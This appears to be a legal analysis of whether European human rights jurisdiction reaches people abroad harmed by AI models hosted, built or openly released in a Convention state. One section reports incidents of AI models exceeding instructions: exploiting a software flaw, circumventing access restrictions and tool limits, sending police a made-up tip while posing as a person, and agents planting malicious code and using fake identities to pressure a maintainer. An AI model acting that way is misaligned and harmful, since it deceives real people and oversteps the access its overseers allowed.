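A server in Paris that sends commands to a hospital computer in Nairobi is technically much like the server in the EncroChat operation, but a different right is at stake. The British government argued that the interference cannot be separated from the person. That argument failed for messages, which can be in London while their author is in Berlin. It would be much stronger if the complaint concerned a death in Kenya, because a patient's life cannot be in a different place from the patient.

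A lawyer for the Nairobi families could answer that the Court accepted some effects abroad in the EncroChat case. But copying a phone's contents to France lets French officials read and use them there. When a hospital's systems fail in Nairobi, all of the harm is in Kenya, even though part of the cause may be in Paris. The Court has repeatedly refused to base jurisdiction on such effects alone.

The server's location therefore matters most in complaints about data. Suppose a woman in Nairobi asks a hosted model about an illness, and the provider keeps her questions on a server in Paris. If the French intelligence services search them, she is in the same position as the researchers in *Wieder*. If a thief copies them because France never required basic security, the interference still takes place in France, but her complaint is about France's failure to act.

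### When the state failed to act

That difference also separates the surveillance cases from most disputes about a private developer. British and French officials did the searching and hacking themselves, whereas a family who blames France for weak regulation cannot cite any such act by French officials.

The argument for treating the omission as territorial is that French officials would carry out the regulatory duty in France, where they would write and apply the rules. French law applies to a server in Paris, and inspectors can enter the building without asking another government. If they never inspect it, the whole failure occurs on French territory. On this view, the deaths in Nairobi are foreign effects of a failure in France, and the EncroChat decision shows that conduct can remain within a state's jurisdiction even when it has effects abroad.

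*Petrović* gives this argument some support, because the Court was willing to examine what Croatia could have done on its own territory about babies who had since been taken to Serbia. But those babies had been born in Croatian hospitals, and the mothers wanted information from Croatian authorities. The patients in Nairobi had no such connection with France.

The 1983 decision about the Northern Irish woman whose husband was murdered in the Republic of Ireland is a closer precedent, and it goes against the families. She lost her complaint against Britain, which also concerned a failure at home followed by a death across the border. The decision is much older than the surveillance cases, but the Registry still uses it in its guide to illustrate the territorial rule.

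The number of people who could complain is another obstacle. In *Wieder* and the EncroChat case, they were people whose communications officials had intercepted or copied, which is a limited group even when it covers 66,000 phones. A failure to regulate a model has no such limit, because its victims may include people who never used the model or heard of the company. Governments also make, or avoid, almost all their decisions on home territory. If that were enough to establish jurisdiction, the four Syrians who applied for visas in Beirut could have relied on the fact that Belgium refused them in Brussels, but the Court rejected their case.

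A narrower rule might cover only deaths in attacks where a server on the state's territory helped by calculating the commands used. It would exclude people harmed by the same model running elsewhere. But French responsibility would still depend on which data centre happened to have free chips that day, and one server could contribute to attacks in dozens of countries. On the present case law, the objection to basing human rights duties on the server's location is stronger than the argument for it when the harm is a death. The argument is much better for data held on a French server, though no known judgment settles the question.

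### Models that acted on other people's websites

The examples so far involve a person who misuses a model. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions that nobody had asked for. During tests and internal use, Claude models had:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have
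- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

Philadelphia police made one incident public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model reached a site where the public can share information about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model presented itself as someone who might know about the case. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

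Suppose Anthropic had designed the test in California, a server in Paris had calculated the model's commands, and the false tip had arrived in Philadelphia. The EncroChat decision would be of little help to a relative of the murder victim who wanted to complain against France. French investigators chose to hack that network, but here no French official would have chosen the website or known about the test, and even Anthropic left the choice of page to chance. The relative would have to rely on France's failure to regulate, with all the difficulties just described.

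The claim would be stronger if a public authority had run the model. The British AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes such a case. During a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it.

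The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are state agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the AI agents internet access, as it usually did then, and that the company's normal cybersecurity safeguards were off. The task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

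If the maintainer lived in the United States, he could compare himself to the EncroChat users, because British officials had started the process that reached him. The government could reply that it never intended the agents to contact anyone. That might matter to whether it had violated a right, but it is a weak argument on attribution, because a state is responsible for officials who exceed their instructions, and these officials chose to connect the agents to the internet. The maintainer would still have to show that fake accounts and pressure over a software project interfered seriously enough with a Convention right.

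The law would be less clear if officials in London ran a model on a server in Virginia. In *Wieder* and the EncroChat case, the officials and the computers were in the same country, so the Court did not have to decide which location mattered. The better test seems to be where officials give the commands, because otherwise a government could escape its duties by renting computers abroad.

### Ships have flags

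International law has long had a rule for ships, which also cross borders with people working and travelling aboard. A ship flies the flag of the state that registered it, and on the high seas only that state has jurisdiction over it. *Mansouri v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights case about the cruise ship passenger, shows how much this rule simplifies the law.

Mr Mansouri had lived lawfully in Italy from 2014 to 2016. When he came back from a visit to Tunisia on 1 May 2016, border police boarded the *Splendid* at Palermo, found that Italy had rejected his application for a new residence permit, and refused him entry. The ship called at two more Italian ports and reached Tunis on 7 May. He said he spent the week locked in a cabin with a barred door. The shipping company said he could leave the cabin whenever he wished, with security staff following at a distance.

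Italy argued that the events fell within Tunisia's jurisdiction because they had ended there. The Grand Chamber considered this irrelevant. Besides the flag and the start in Italian waters, it relied on the ship's Italian owner and on the Italian law that governed the captain's duties. Together these facts established Italian jurisdiction for the whole voyage, including the last stretch in Tunisian waters.

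AI models have no equivalent of a ship's flag state. No treaty requires a developer to register a model with one state, or gives such a state jurisdiction over the model wherever it runs. The nearest equivalent is the country where the developer has its seat, but the same weights, unlike a ship, can be in use in many countries at once.

A flag would not help the Nairobi families much anyway. Mr Mansouri was on board and under the captain's authority, whereas people whom a model harms from a distance are more like the crew of another ship. Statewatch's *Jurisprudence updates* explains that in the Libyan rescue case, the Court found that Italy did not control the Libyan vessel's crew. The Court favoured physical control over a "functional" idea of jurisdiction based on a state's public powers, which it rejected.

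### If a state orders a developer to act

*Mansouri* is also relevant to the conduct of private companies. The border police had ordered the captain to take Mr Mansouri back, warning that he risked up to three years in prison and a fine of up to €15,000 if he negligently let his passenger escape. Italy argued that the captain was a private employee and that the police had not told him how to carry out the order. In its *Grand Chamber inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that the captain had exercised public authority from when he received the task until the voyage ended, so Italy was responsible for what he did. The Court nevertheless declared the complaints inadmissible. It rejected the detention complaint because Mr Mansouri had not first used the remedies available in Italy.

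Most orders to AI developers would not have this effect. A law requiring a company to make its model refuse dangerous requests regulates the company's own business, just as food safety law regulates a bakery. The captain, by contrast, was enforcing the state's immigration decision against a particular person.

Suppose, however, that France ordered a company with servers in Paris to search every user's conversations for plans to attack hospitals and report suspects to the police. The company would be doing police work. France could hardly avoid responsibility by leaving the details to the company's engineers, because a similar argument by Italy failed. *Wieder* suggests that a user in Nairobi would be within French jurisdiction for a privacy complaint, because the search would take place in France.

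Awkwardly, France could owe a Kenyan user a duty to respect her privacy when it looks for attackers, but owe a Kenyan patient no duty to look for attackers at all. A government that worried only about its liability in Strasbourg would then have a reason to search less. But the duties differ in scope, because the privacy duty applies to people whose messages France has chosen to search, while a duty to prevent attacks could extend to anyone in the world.

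An order to disable a model can also cause harm abroad. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer. If France gave a similar order to a company in Paris, a hospital in Nairobi that relied on its model to check drug doses could lose the service overnight. If patients died, their families could complain of a French act that stopped servers in France, which resembles the EncroChat operation. But the deaths would also be foreign effects of a decision taken at home, and the Court held in the visa case that such effects were not enough to establish jurisdiction. The Court would probably follow the visa case, because French officials would have had no contact with the patients and would not have taken anything from them.

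A state may also need another government to carry out its order. According to the guide by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the Court set out a general rule for such cases in 2024, when it ruled on Italy's attempt to recover an ancient statue from the J. Paul Getty Trust in California. If one state starts a measure under its own law and a treaty requires another state to carry it out, the measure may be attributed to the state that requested it. If a French judge used a treaty to have American police seize a developer's records, France might therefore have to answer for the seizure. The rule would not make France responsible for safety measures it never requested.

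### American models on European servers

Models built outside Europe sometimes run inside it. Microsoft, for example, has offered OpenAI's models from data centres in Sweden and France. Customers can keep processing in a chosen region or use a global service, in which Microsoft may send a request to any region where the model is available.

Suppose the attack on Lyon used a Californian model running in Sweden. France's Article 1 jurisdiction would not change, because the patients died on French territory, but its practical options would improve. A French judge could use a European Investigation Order, the EU procedure by which France shared the EncroChat data, to ask Sweden for server records that might show which accounts the attackers had used. The Court could reasonably expect France to make that request, which is far easier than persuading the United States to act.

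With the server on its territory, Sweden would become a host state, even though the model's developer was American. Swedish officials could enter the building, secure the records and, if Swedish law allowed it, order the operator to close an account or stop the service. They could not retrain the model, and the provider could quickly move the work to another country. Patients in a Swedish hospital are within Sweden's jurisdiction anyway, but their government could do more for them if the server were also in Sweden, so the Court might expect more of it.

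The families in Lyon could name Sweden as well as France in their complaint, but each state would answer only for events on its own territory. Against Sweden, they would face the same difficulty as the Northern Irish widow. Lyon, unlike Nairobi, is in a Convention state, but this would help them little because the widow's husband also died in a Convention state.

They would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt where the model had run, and with a global service, only the provider may know which data centre handled a request. One attack could involve hundreds of requests, some processed in Sweden and others in Virginia. If jurisdiction depended on the server's location, a provider could prevent a European state from having jurisdiction by routing requests elsewhere.

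## Must a state protect people abroad from a model built on its territory?

A provider can send a request to a data centre in another country within seconds, but its offices and engineers are much harder to move. Mistral is based in Paris, and Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet, is based in London. French and British officials can visit these companies, and both countries' parliaments can pass laws that bind them. The two governments could therefore prevent some of the harm that a badly regulated model might do abroad.

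The Court and the former European Commission of Human Rights have considered several complaints that someone abroad was harmed because a state failed to control a danger on its own territory. The complainants lost the cases closest to AI, but for different reasons, some of which apply to an AI model better than others.

### Mines sold to Iraq

The closest case involving a dangerous product exported under weak rules is *Tugar v. Italy* (1995), decided by the European Commission of Human Rights. In 1982 an Italian company agreed to supply Iraq with 5.75 million anti-personnel mines. Three years later, during its war with Iran, Iraq laid Italian mines in the Chowman valley. The mines had no mechanism to destroy or disarm themselves. In April 1993 Rasheed Haje Tugar, an Iraqi mine clearer, stepped on one and lost his lower right leg.

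Italy had no specific law on arms exports at the time of the sale. Exporters needed a licence from the trade ministry under a rule that covered goods in general. The procedure was secret, and officials had very wide discretion. A 1990 law introduced stricter controls. In 1991, a court in Brescia found the company and others guilty of illegal arms trafficking to Iraq.

Mr Tugar argued that Italy had breached Article 2 either by knowingly allowing the sale of the mines or by having no effective licensing system to prevent it. He did not hold Italy responsible for how Iraq had used the mines. The families in Nairobi would make a similar argument about French rules on AI.

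Mr Tugar relied on *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), in which the Court held that Britain would breach the Convention if it extradited a murder suspect to the United States, where he could spend years on death row. Mr Tugar argued that Italy had also exposed someone to danger in another country.

The Commission disagreed. It reasoned that extradition is an act of jurisdiction and can expose a particular person to an immediate risk. Italy's failure to legislate on arms sales had no such direct effect on Mr Tugar. Iraq's use of the mines was "the direct and decisive cause" of his injury, and the consequences of Italy's failure were "too remote" to make Italy responsible. The Commission added that the Convention does not guarantee a right to have arms transfers regulated.

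Parts of this reasoning are out of date. The Commission wrote nine years before *Öneryıldız* set out what rules on dangerous activities must cover. The Court now asks whether a missing measure had a real prospect of reducing the harm, which is easier to meet than a test of whether the state's failure was the decisive cause. The provider of a hosted model is also less remote from the victims than the Italian company that made the mine, which had lost control of its product years before the explosion. A provider in Paris processes the attackers' requests as they make them and can refuse each one.

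Other parts still count against the families. Criminals who attack a hospital decide for themselves to do harm, as the Iraqi army did. The distinction between a decision about a particular person and a general failure to legislate also fits the later case law, in which the Court has looked for a specific link between the state and the victim.

### A murder across the Irish border

In the European Commission of Human Rights' *W. v. the United Kingdom* (1983), a Northern Irish widow failed to hold the United Kingdom responsible for her husband's murder in the Republic of Ireland. The Commission's companion decision, *W v Ireland* (1983), dealt partly with the reverse situation. She blamed the Irish government for her brother's murder in Northern Ireland on 16 April 1981, arguing that it had not done enough to prevent terrorism there.

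The Commission accepted that a killing by terrorists can raise the question of whether a state protected life. It based jurisdiction on where the victim had been, not on where his relative lived. Under this rule, a woman's residence in Marseille would not bring her father's death in Nairobi within French jurisdiction, but a family in Nairobi could complain about a relative who died in Lyon.

The applicant's brother had not been within Irish jurisdiction. No Irish agent had exercised authority over him, and she had not shown that any specific act or omission by the Irish authorities had contributed to his murder. The Commission took into account that the person charged with the murder lived in Northern Ireland.

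A lawyer could read this as leaving room for a case in which the killers had prepared in the Republic and the Irish police had ignored a precise warning about them. The AI equivalent would be a case in which French police knew someone was using a model in Paris to plan an attack on a named hospital abroad and did nothing. A general complaint that French AI law is too weak would be much closer to the complaint that failed.

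### Six young people and 33 states

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights dealt with these questions at much greater length in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). The applicants were six young people in Portugal, the youngest aged eight when they applied in September 2020. Three of them shared a home less than an hour's drive from forest fires that killed more than sixty people in the summer of 2017, and ash covered their garden. The applicants said that heatwaves made it hard to sleep or spend time outdoors, and that they feared worse to come.

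They complained against every member of the European Union and against Norway, Russia, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. They later withdrew the complaint against Ukraine because of the war. They argued that these states contributed to climate change by allowing emissions on their territory, exporting fossil fuels and importing goods whose production caused emissions. They also argued that the states let companies under their jurisdiction extract fossil fuels abroad or finance the extraction. This last argument resembles a complaint that France lets a company in Paris sell a dangerous model around the world.

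Portugal had jurisdiction because the applicants lived there. They accepted that none of the established exceptions brought them within the jurisdiction of the other states, and asked the Court to recognise a new one based on the "special features" of climate change.

The Court agreed with them that states have ultimate control over the public and private activities on their territory that produce greenhouse gases, and that these activities have a causal, though complex, relationship to harm to people abroad. It also agreed that climate change threatens humanity's existence, which sets it apart from other situations of cause and effect. But the Court held that these facts did not entitle it to create a new ground of jurisdiction or widen an existing one.

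The table sets out the applicants' other arguments and how the Court's answers would affect a claim about a model built in Paris.

| What the applicants relied on | Why the Court rejected it | A model built in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| The gravity of the harm and the urgency of the duties they wanted the Court to impose | A duty, however important, applies only to people already within the state's jurisdiction | A higher death toll in Nairobi would not help the families |
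| The states' capacity to reduce emissions, when Portugal could not solve the problem alone | Being able to take a decision that affects someone abroad is not enough | France's power over the developer does not give it jurisdiction over the patients |
| The lack of any other way to hold the foreign states to account | Each state answers for its own share, and a United Nations process deals with climate change | Portugal answers for its own conduct in Lisbon, but no other Convention state answers for Nairobi |
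| The "exceptional circumstances" mentioned in the Belgian visa case | That phrase did not create a separate test, and the Court still looks for authority or control over the person | The families would need to show such control |
| Their citizenship of the European Union | It does not give other member states control over them or the place where they suffer harm | A Portuguese patient's EU citizenship would not help against France |
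| Environmental treaties and the decisions of other human rights bodies | The treaties mainly govern relations between states, and the other bodies use a different idea of jurisdiction | A ruling by one of those bodies would not bind the Court |

### Control over a person's interests

The applicants' most ambitious proposal was that jurisdiction should depend on "control over the applicants' Convention interests", meaning the things the Convention protects, such as a person's life, health and home. France has no power over a teenager in Portugal, but the emissions it permits help determine how hot her bedroom gets in August. The applicants also argued that the states had known for decades what the effects would be and that those effects would last.

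This proposal would fit the situation of an AI model's victims well. The safety rules that France applies to a developer could affect whether a Nairobi patient's ventilator keeps working, even though French officials have no control over the patient.

The Court rejected the proposed change, calling it a "radical departure" from established principles. The case law required control over the person, except in a special line of cases on intentional killing by state agents.

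The Court's main concern was where jurisdiction would end. Because climate change affects the whole world, almost anyone could come within the jurisdiction of any Convention state, and governments would not know in advance to whom they owed duties. The Court said this would turn the Convention into a "global climate-change treaty". Some interveners had suggested extending jurisdiction only to people in Convention states, but the Court considered this limit artificial because the causes and effects of climate change extend beyond Europe.

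The complaint against Portugal failed as well, because the applicants had gone straight to Strasbourg without first using the Portuguese courts.

### Is a model more like a power station or the climate?

The Court confined its decision to the effects of climate change and expressly did not address jurisdiction in other situations, such as "more localised transboundary environmental harm". A chemical plant near Strasbourg that poisoned wells on the German side of the Rhine would be an example of such harm.

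It also explained that greenhouse gases are different because they come from ordinary activities such as farming, transport and heating homes, and their sources generally cannot be narrowed down to particular installations. Their harm also arises through a long chain of effects, so it is hard to establish how much one country's emissions contributed to a heatwave in another.

A harmful AI model is more like the chemical plant on these points. It comes from one company with a known address, and the provider's records might show that the attackers used it. France could regulate its few large developers without changing how the whole population travels or heats its homes.

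However, officials licensing a chemical plant could count the villages downstream, whereas the people a model might harm are as widely scattered as the victims of climate change. A claim over one attack would avoid the Court's difficulty with tracing causes, but it would still raise the Court's worry about how many people the Convention would cover.

The worry about expanding states' responsibilities without limit would probably decide the case. The Court described it as a more important reason for its decision than legal uncertainty. The Court's reservation about localised harm gives little reason to expect a different result, because it only leaves the question open. A strict requirement of control over the person would exclude the villagers across the Rhine too.

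Rocha (2024), in *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts*, considers the decision consistent with the Court's earlier case law but says it exposes a gap in human rights protection. He also points out that, unlike the Court, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child accept that control over the source of the harm can be enough to establish jurisdiction.

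### The decisions that followed

On 7 May 2025 the European Court of Human Rights rejected two more climate complaints against most European states. The applicant in *Elena De Conto against Italy and 32 Others* came from a town where a violent storm in October 2018 had caused floods and landslides, and she said that such disasters gave her severe anxiety. The applicant in *Daniela Uricchio against Italy and 31 Others* complained of allergies and breathing problems that worsened in the heat, and of nightmares after a flood in Matera.

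In each case, the Court found in a single paragraph that the foreign states had no jurisdiction, mostly by referring to *Duarte Agostinho*. Völkerrechtsblog's *New ECtHR Climate Cases* (2025) notes that these were the first climate cases decided by a three-judge committee. This suggests that the Court considers the point settled for climate change, but the two decisions add little to the reasoning because neither applicant had made any specific argument about jurisdiction abroad.

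The complaints against Italy failed because neither woman had produced enough evidence that climate change had affected her health or endangered her life. The Court had declared nine climate cases inadmissible by December 2025, according to ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025). Families who lost relatives in a hospital attack would find it easier to show that they were victims, but they would still have to establish jurisdiction.

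### Three other theories of jurisdiction

Scholars had proposed several accounts of jurisdiction before *Duarte Agostinho*. Among them, the account by Yuval Shany, an Israeli international lawyer, would protect people abroad most broadly. In *Taking Universality Seriously* (2013), he argued for a functional approach, under which a state's duties follow from its power to affect a person's rights. He would limit these duties to cases where the potential effect is direct, significant and foreseeable, or where the state and the person have a special legal relationship.

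Shany's conditions are meant to address the problem that later troubled the Court, but they are hard to apply to AI. The deaths of hospital patients are significant, though it is less clear that they are a direct effect of French regulation if criminals chose the target and carried out the attack. The link would be more direct if an AI agent running in Paris broke into the hospital without anyone asking it to. As for foreseeability, a ministry might foresee that someone will attack a hospital somewhere but have no reason to think of Nairobi.

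The Court has also moved away from this functional approach. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the applicants relied on foreseeability and the states' capacity to act, but the Court still required control over the person. A year later, in the Libyan rescue case, it rejected another functional argument, based on Italy's public powers.

Milanovic argues in *Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Treaties* (2011) that a state's duty to respect rights, by not violating them through its own agents, should apply everywhere, because a state can always control its agents. He argues that the duty to protect people from others should apply only in territory the state controls, because the state needs police, courts and laws to carry it out.

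Under this theory, states would not have the limitless responsibility for omissions that worries the Court. France would breach a duty to someone in Nairobi if its intelligence officers used a model to kill them. If criminals used a model that France had failed to regulate, it would owe the patients nothing, because it does not control Kenya. But the practical justification is weaker here, because although France could not police Nairobi, it already has the laws and inspectors it would need to regulate a company in Paris.

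An act can also be hard to tell from an omission. Suppose a French ministry gave the developer computing time on a public supercomputer without setting safety conditions. The families would call this French support for a dangerous activity, while the government would call it a failure to regulate a private company. Even if the families were right, the criminals' attack would not be an act of the French state.

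The Court has not adopted Milanovic's division, but its decisions often match it. It found jurisdiction when British and French officials searched or copied the data of people abroad, but not when states had failed to limit emissions. Other decisions do not fit the division. NATO's bombing of Belgrade was an act, yet the Court found no jurisdiction. Moldova had jurisdiction over the boy who drowned in Romania, even though the complaint concerned a failure to protect him.

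The legal philosopher Samantha Besson defends a narrower view in *The Extraterritoriality of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2012). She treats jurisdiction as a relationship of authority, in which a state makes rules for people, expects them to obey and owes them rights in return. Force or influence alone does not create that relationship.

Under Besson's theory, French AI law would address the developer in Paris, and perhaps a customer in Kenya who had to prove her identity under French rules before using the model, but not a patient who had never heard of the company. The theory therefore explains why the patient's death would fall outside French jurisdiction, but the only reason it gives her family to accept that result is that France never governed her.

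The Court touched on the same idea in *Duarte Agostinho* when it accepted the applicants' point that people abroad are outside the democratic process of the state whose emissions harm them. This point can support either side. If a state owes rights only to the people it governs, foreigners have no claim. But because foreigners cannot vote for a government that would protect them, they need a court more than residents do.

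Of the three theories, only Shany's could help the Nairobi families after an attack by private criminals, and only if judges interpreted "direct" broadly. Milanovic's theory is probably the best guide to how the Court would treat AI cases, although the Court would have to explain the result in its own terms.

### Protecting foreigners by protecting residents

France's duty to protect people on its own territory may also benefit people abroad, to whom it does not owe that duty. A model built in Paris could also help someone attack a hospital in Lyon, and France must protect the patients there. Because the developer is in France, the state could order many measures, such as tests before release, that it could only request from a company in California.

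Many of these measures protect people everywhere. If the model refuses to help break into hospital networks, it will normally refuse whether the hospital is in Lyon, Lisbon or Nairobi. Similarly, a gas-extraction system at Ümraniye would have protected a foreign visitor as well as the people who lived beside the tip.

The United Kingdom owes its own residents the same duty regarding Google DeepMind. But it relies on voluntary testing, so people abroad can't currently count on British law for much indirect protection.

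Only the people to whom the state owes the duty can enforce it in Strasbourg, and only on their own behalf. In *M. v. the United Kingdom and Ireland* (1985), a woman complained to the European Commission of Human Rights after gunmen shot her husband dead at their home in Armagh. She asked for "a proper level of general security" wherever terrorists threatened people, rather than special treatment for herself. The Commission replied that an individual can complain only about her own rights, and it considered only her family's situation. For the same reason, a resident of Paris could not bring a complaint on behalf of patients in Nairobi.

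This indirect protection also works only if French residents face the same danger. The mines that Italy allowed a company to sell to Iraq posed little threat to people in Italy, so a duty to protect Italian residents would not have saved Mr Tugar's leg. An AI company could create a similar situation by selling a drug-dosing model only to hospitals in East Africa, or by applying its strictest safeguards only to European users. If the model then gave dangerous advice in Nairobi, no French patient would have a complaint that could force France to act.

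With general-purpose models, risks at home are harder to separate from risks abroad. Hospitals in Lyon and Nairobi may run the same software, and a model that can find a flaw in it endangers both. An attacker in Kenya can also use the model against targets in France, so a French government that looked only at how customers in France used it would miss part of the risk to its own residents.

### Oil that other countries burn

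A Norwegian case gives some support to the idea that a state should consider effects abroad before approving a dangerous activity. According to Millet News' *European Court of Human Rights sets key climate precedent* (2025), two environmental groups and six activists complained that Norway had allowed oil exploration in the Barents Sea without assessing its effect on the climate. Most of the greenhouse gases from oil come from burning it, often in the country that buys it.

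In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Court required an adequate and timely assessment. Loyens & Loeff's *The core of the Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway ruling* explains that the assessment must also be comprehensive. Millet News reports that it must cover the project's full global effect on the climate, including emissions from fuel burned abroad.

The EFTA Court, which interprets the European single-market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, had reached a similar result under different law in its *Judgment in Case E-18/24* (2025). Greenpeace's *Victory for youth and environmentalists in European supranational court*, a statement from one side of the dispute, reports that assessments of new drilling must count the emissions from burning the oil and gas, wherever it is burned. Norway had left these emissions out when it gave its approvals.

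Norway still won *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025) at the European Court of Human Rights. Heri and Jamali (2025) report in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that the judges unanimously found no violation of Article 8 and also rejected claims about discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights. According to the Registry's summary of the judgment, people affected could effectively challenge a project's authorisation. The judgment became final on 28 January 2026.

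Norway's duty to assess what happens when other countries burn its oil only partly supports a similar duty for France to assess what happens when other countries use its models. Oil burned in Asia adds to the warming that people in Norway experience, so Norway had to consider foreign emissions to protect its own residents. The judgment does not establish a duty towards the people who live where the oil is burned.

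Whether the reasoning applies to AI therefore depends on the kind of harm. If a model helped someone in Nairobi create a contagious virus, the disease could reach Paris within days. A French assessment that ignored misuse abroad would be as incomplete as a climate assessment that ignored exported oil. A computer failure at one Nairobi hospital would usually not spread beyond the city. French officials might still have to study how the model could cause such a failure, because the same method might work in Lyon, but they would not have to study weaknesses specific to Kenyan hospitals.

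The duty in the Norwegian case also arose because the state was deciding whether to permit an activity, but no French or British authority is known to license the training of AI models. The AI Act's risk assessment duty covers risks across the Union, so a developer could comply with it while giving little thought to risks in Kenya.

### The deaths in Lisbon

In variant B of the invented case, attackers use a model built and hosted in Paris, and patients die in Lisbon and Nairobi. The families in Lisbon can complain that Portugal failed to protect its hospitals.

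Portugal would find it harder to claim that it could do nothing about a French model than France would about a Californian one. It could ask French police to secure the server's records and French regulators to deal with the developer, and it could raise the danger with the European Commission. These authorities all work within European rules that Portugal shares. A government that knew of the danger would struggle to explain why it never contacted them.

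A complaint against France would probably fail at the first stage. In *Duarte Agostinho* the Court assumed that each state would answer to the people within its jurisdiction for its own share of responsibility. That approach is less satisfactory for AI than for the climate, because Portugal can reduce its own emissions but cannot retrain a model in Paris. If Portugal did everything it reasonably could and the patients died because France had failed to supervise the developer, the families might not be able to win a claim against either state.

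The families would have a better argument if France had failed to act on a specific warning. Suppose the provider told French police on a Monday that a user was preparing an attack on a named hospital in Lisbon, but the officer who filed the report told no one, and the attack came on Thursday. The families could point to one source, one hospital and the kind of specific omission that was absent from *W v Ireland*. A ruling in their favour would not make France responsible for everyone in the world.

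France would reply that knowing about a danger to someone abroad does not create jurisdiction. It knew which of its citizens were in the Syrian camps, yet the Court found no jurisdiction over the complaint about their treatment. The families could answer that France would have needed an operation in Syria to help the people in the camps, whereas a police officer in Paris needed only to telephone Lisbon. No known judgment decides between these arguments. The families' case would be reasonable, but the Court would have to go further than it has before to accept it.

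Portugal could also bring its own case against France, since the Convention allows one member state to sue another. That would give the families a more powerful supporter, but the Court would still ask whether the patients had been within French jurisdiction.

### The deaths in Nairobi

The families in Nairobi would have to meet the same test against France. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the Court said there was no risk of a gap in the protection of Convention rights, because every state concerned was answerable to the people within its own jurisdiction. Kenya has its own human rights duties, but it has never had any under the Convention.

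One of the reasons in *Tugar* is a weak argument against these families' claims. The Commission recalled that the Convention does not require its members to impose Convention standards on other states. But French safety rules for a developer in Paris would impose nothing on Kenya, and France could apply them without sending officials abroad.

Even so, the families would probably lose. They could not show that France controlled the patients, and they would be asking the Court to accept that a failure in Paris created duties to people anywhere. Their chances would improve if French police had ignored a warning that named the Nairobi hospital, but under the present case law they still could not be confident of winning. Without such a warning, the Court would most likely dismiss the complaint before examining France's rules on AI.

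The families of patients killed in Lyon by the same model could get a court to examine those rules. If they won, France might have to strengthen its control over the developer, which would make hospitals in Nairobi safer. The families of patients who had already died in Nairobi would get nothing from the judgment.

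## What changes when a model's weights are published for download?

French rules that make a developer in Paris improve its model can protect hospitals in Nairobi as well as in Lyon, but only while attackers depend on the developer's servers. Once the model's weights are published, attackers can run their own copies, which neither the developer nor the French state can change.

### What the developer gives up

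Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The developer can delete the download page or publish a corrected version, but saved copies of the old files keep working.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. The provider of a hosted model can notice that one account has asked about the same hospital's network three nights in a row, but the developer receives no record of what someone does with a copy on a private machine.

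Other people can modify the model. Further training can teach it to read Portuguese medical notes, but it can also weaken its safeguards. Some of a hosted model's safeguards are separate programs on the provider's servers, which aren't included in the download. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that developer-controlled safeguards can achieve little.

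The host state therefore loses its power over the source of the danger on the day of release. It can still fine the developer or forbid its next release, but neither measure affects the existing copies. By contrast, officials at Ümraniye could have had the gas drawn off even if they had acted late.

### Three releases in late 2026

Mistral offered its Large 4 model as a hosted preview from 6 October 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company had trained the model in its own European data centres and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights. The weights were on Hugging Face by 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

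During those three weeks Mistral could still have withdrawn the model. A French law could have required an independent test and postponed the release until the company had dealt with the results. No such French law is known, and EU law may limit how much France can add to the AI Act. But the Commission already had the power to evaluate Large 4 and request changes while the weights were still on Mistral's servers, because offering a model to European customers over the internet counts as placing it on the EU market.

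Officials who tested the model on 6 October would have examined a weaker version than the public later downloaded, because Mistral continued training it during the preview. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well AI agents program, rose from 28% to 41% before the release.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company began offering hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available. Only China could have forbidden this release. If European customers could use the hosted version, the Commission could have requested changes and threatened a fine, but twelve days is very little time for a unit of 36 people to evaluate a model. France could at least have tested the model through an ordinary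 account and warned its hospitals before the weights came out.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data as a precaution. Constantin reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the public still received a far better hacking tool than before. The gap in training stays with the downloaded files, unlike a filter on a server, although further training may fill it.

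China may become stricter about open weights. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that Beijing is weighing their security risks against its innovation strategy, and that policy analysts think regulation may soon change.

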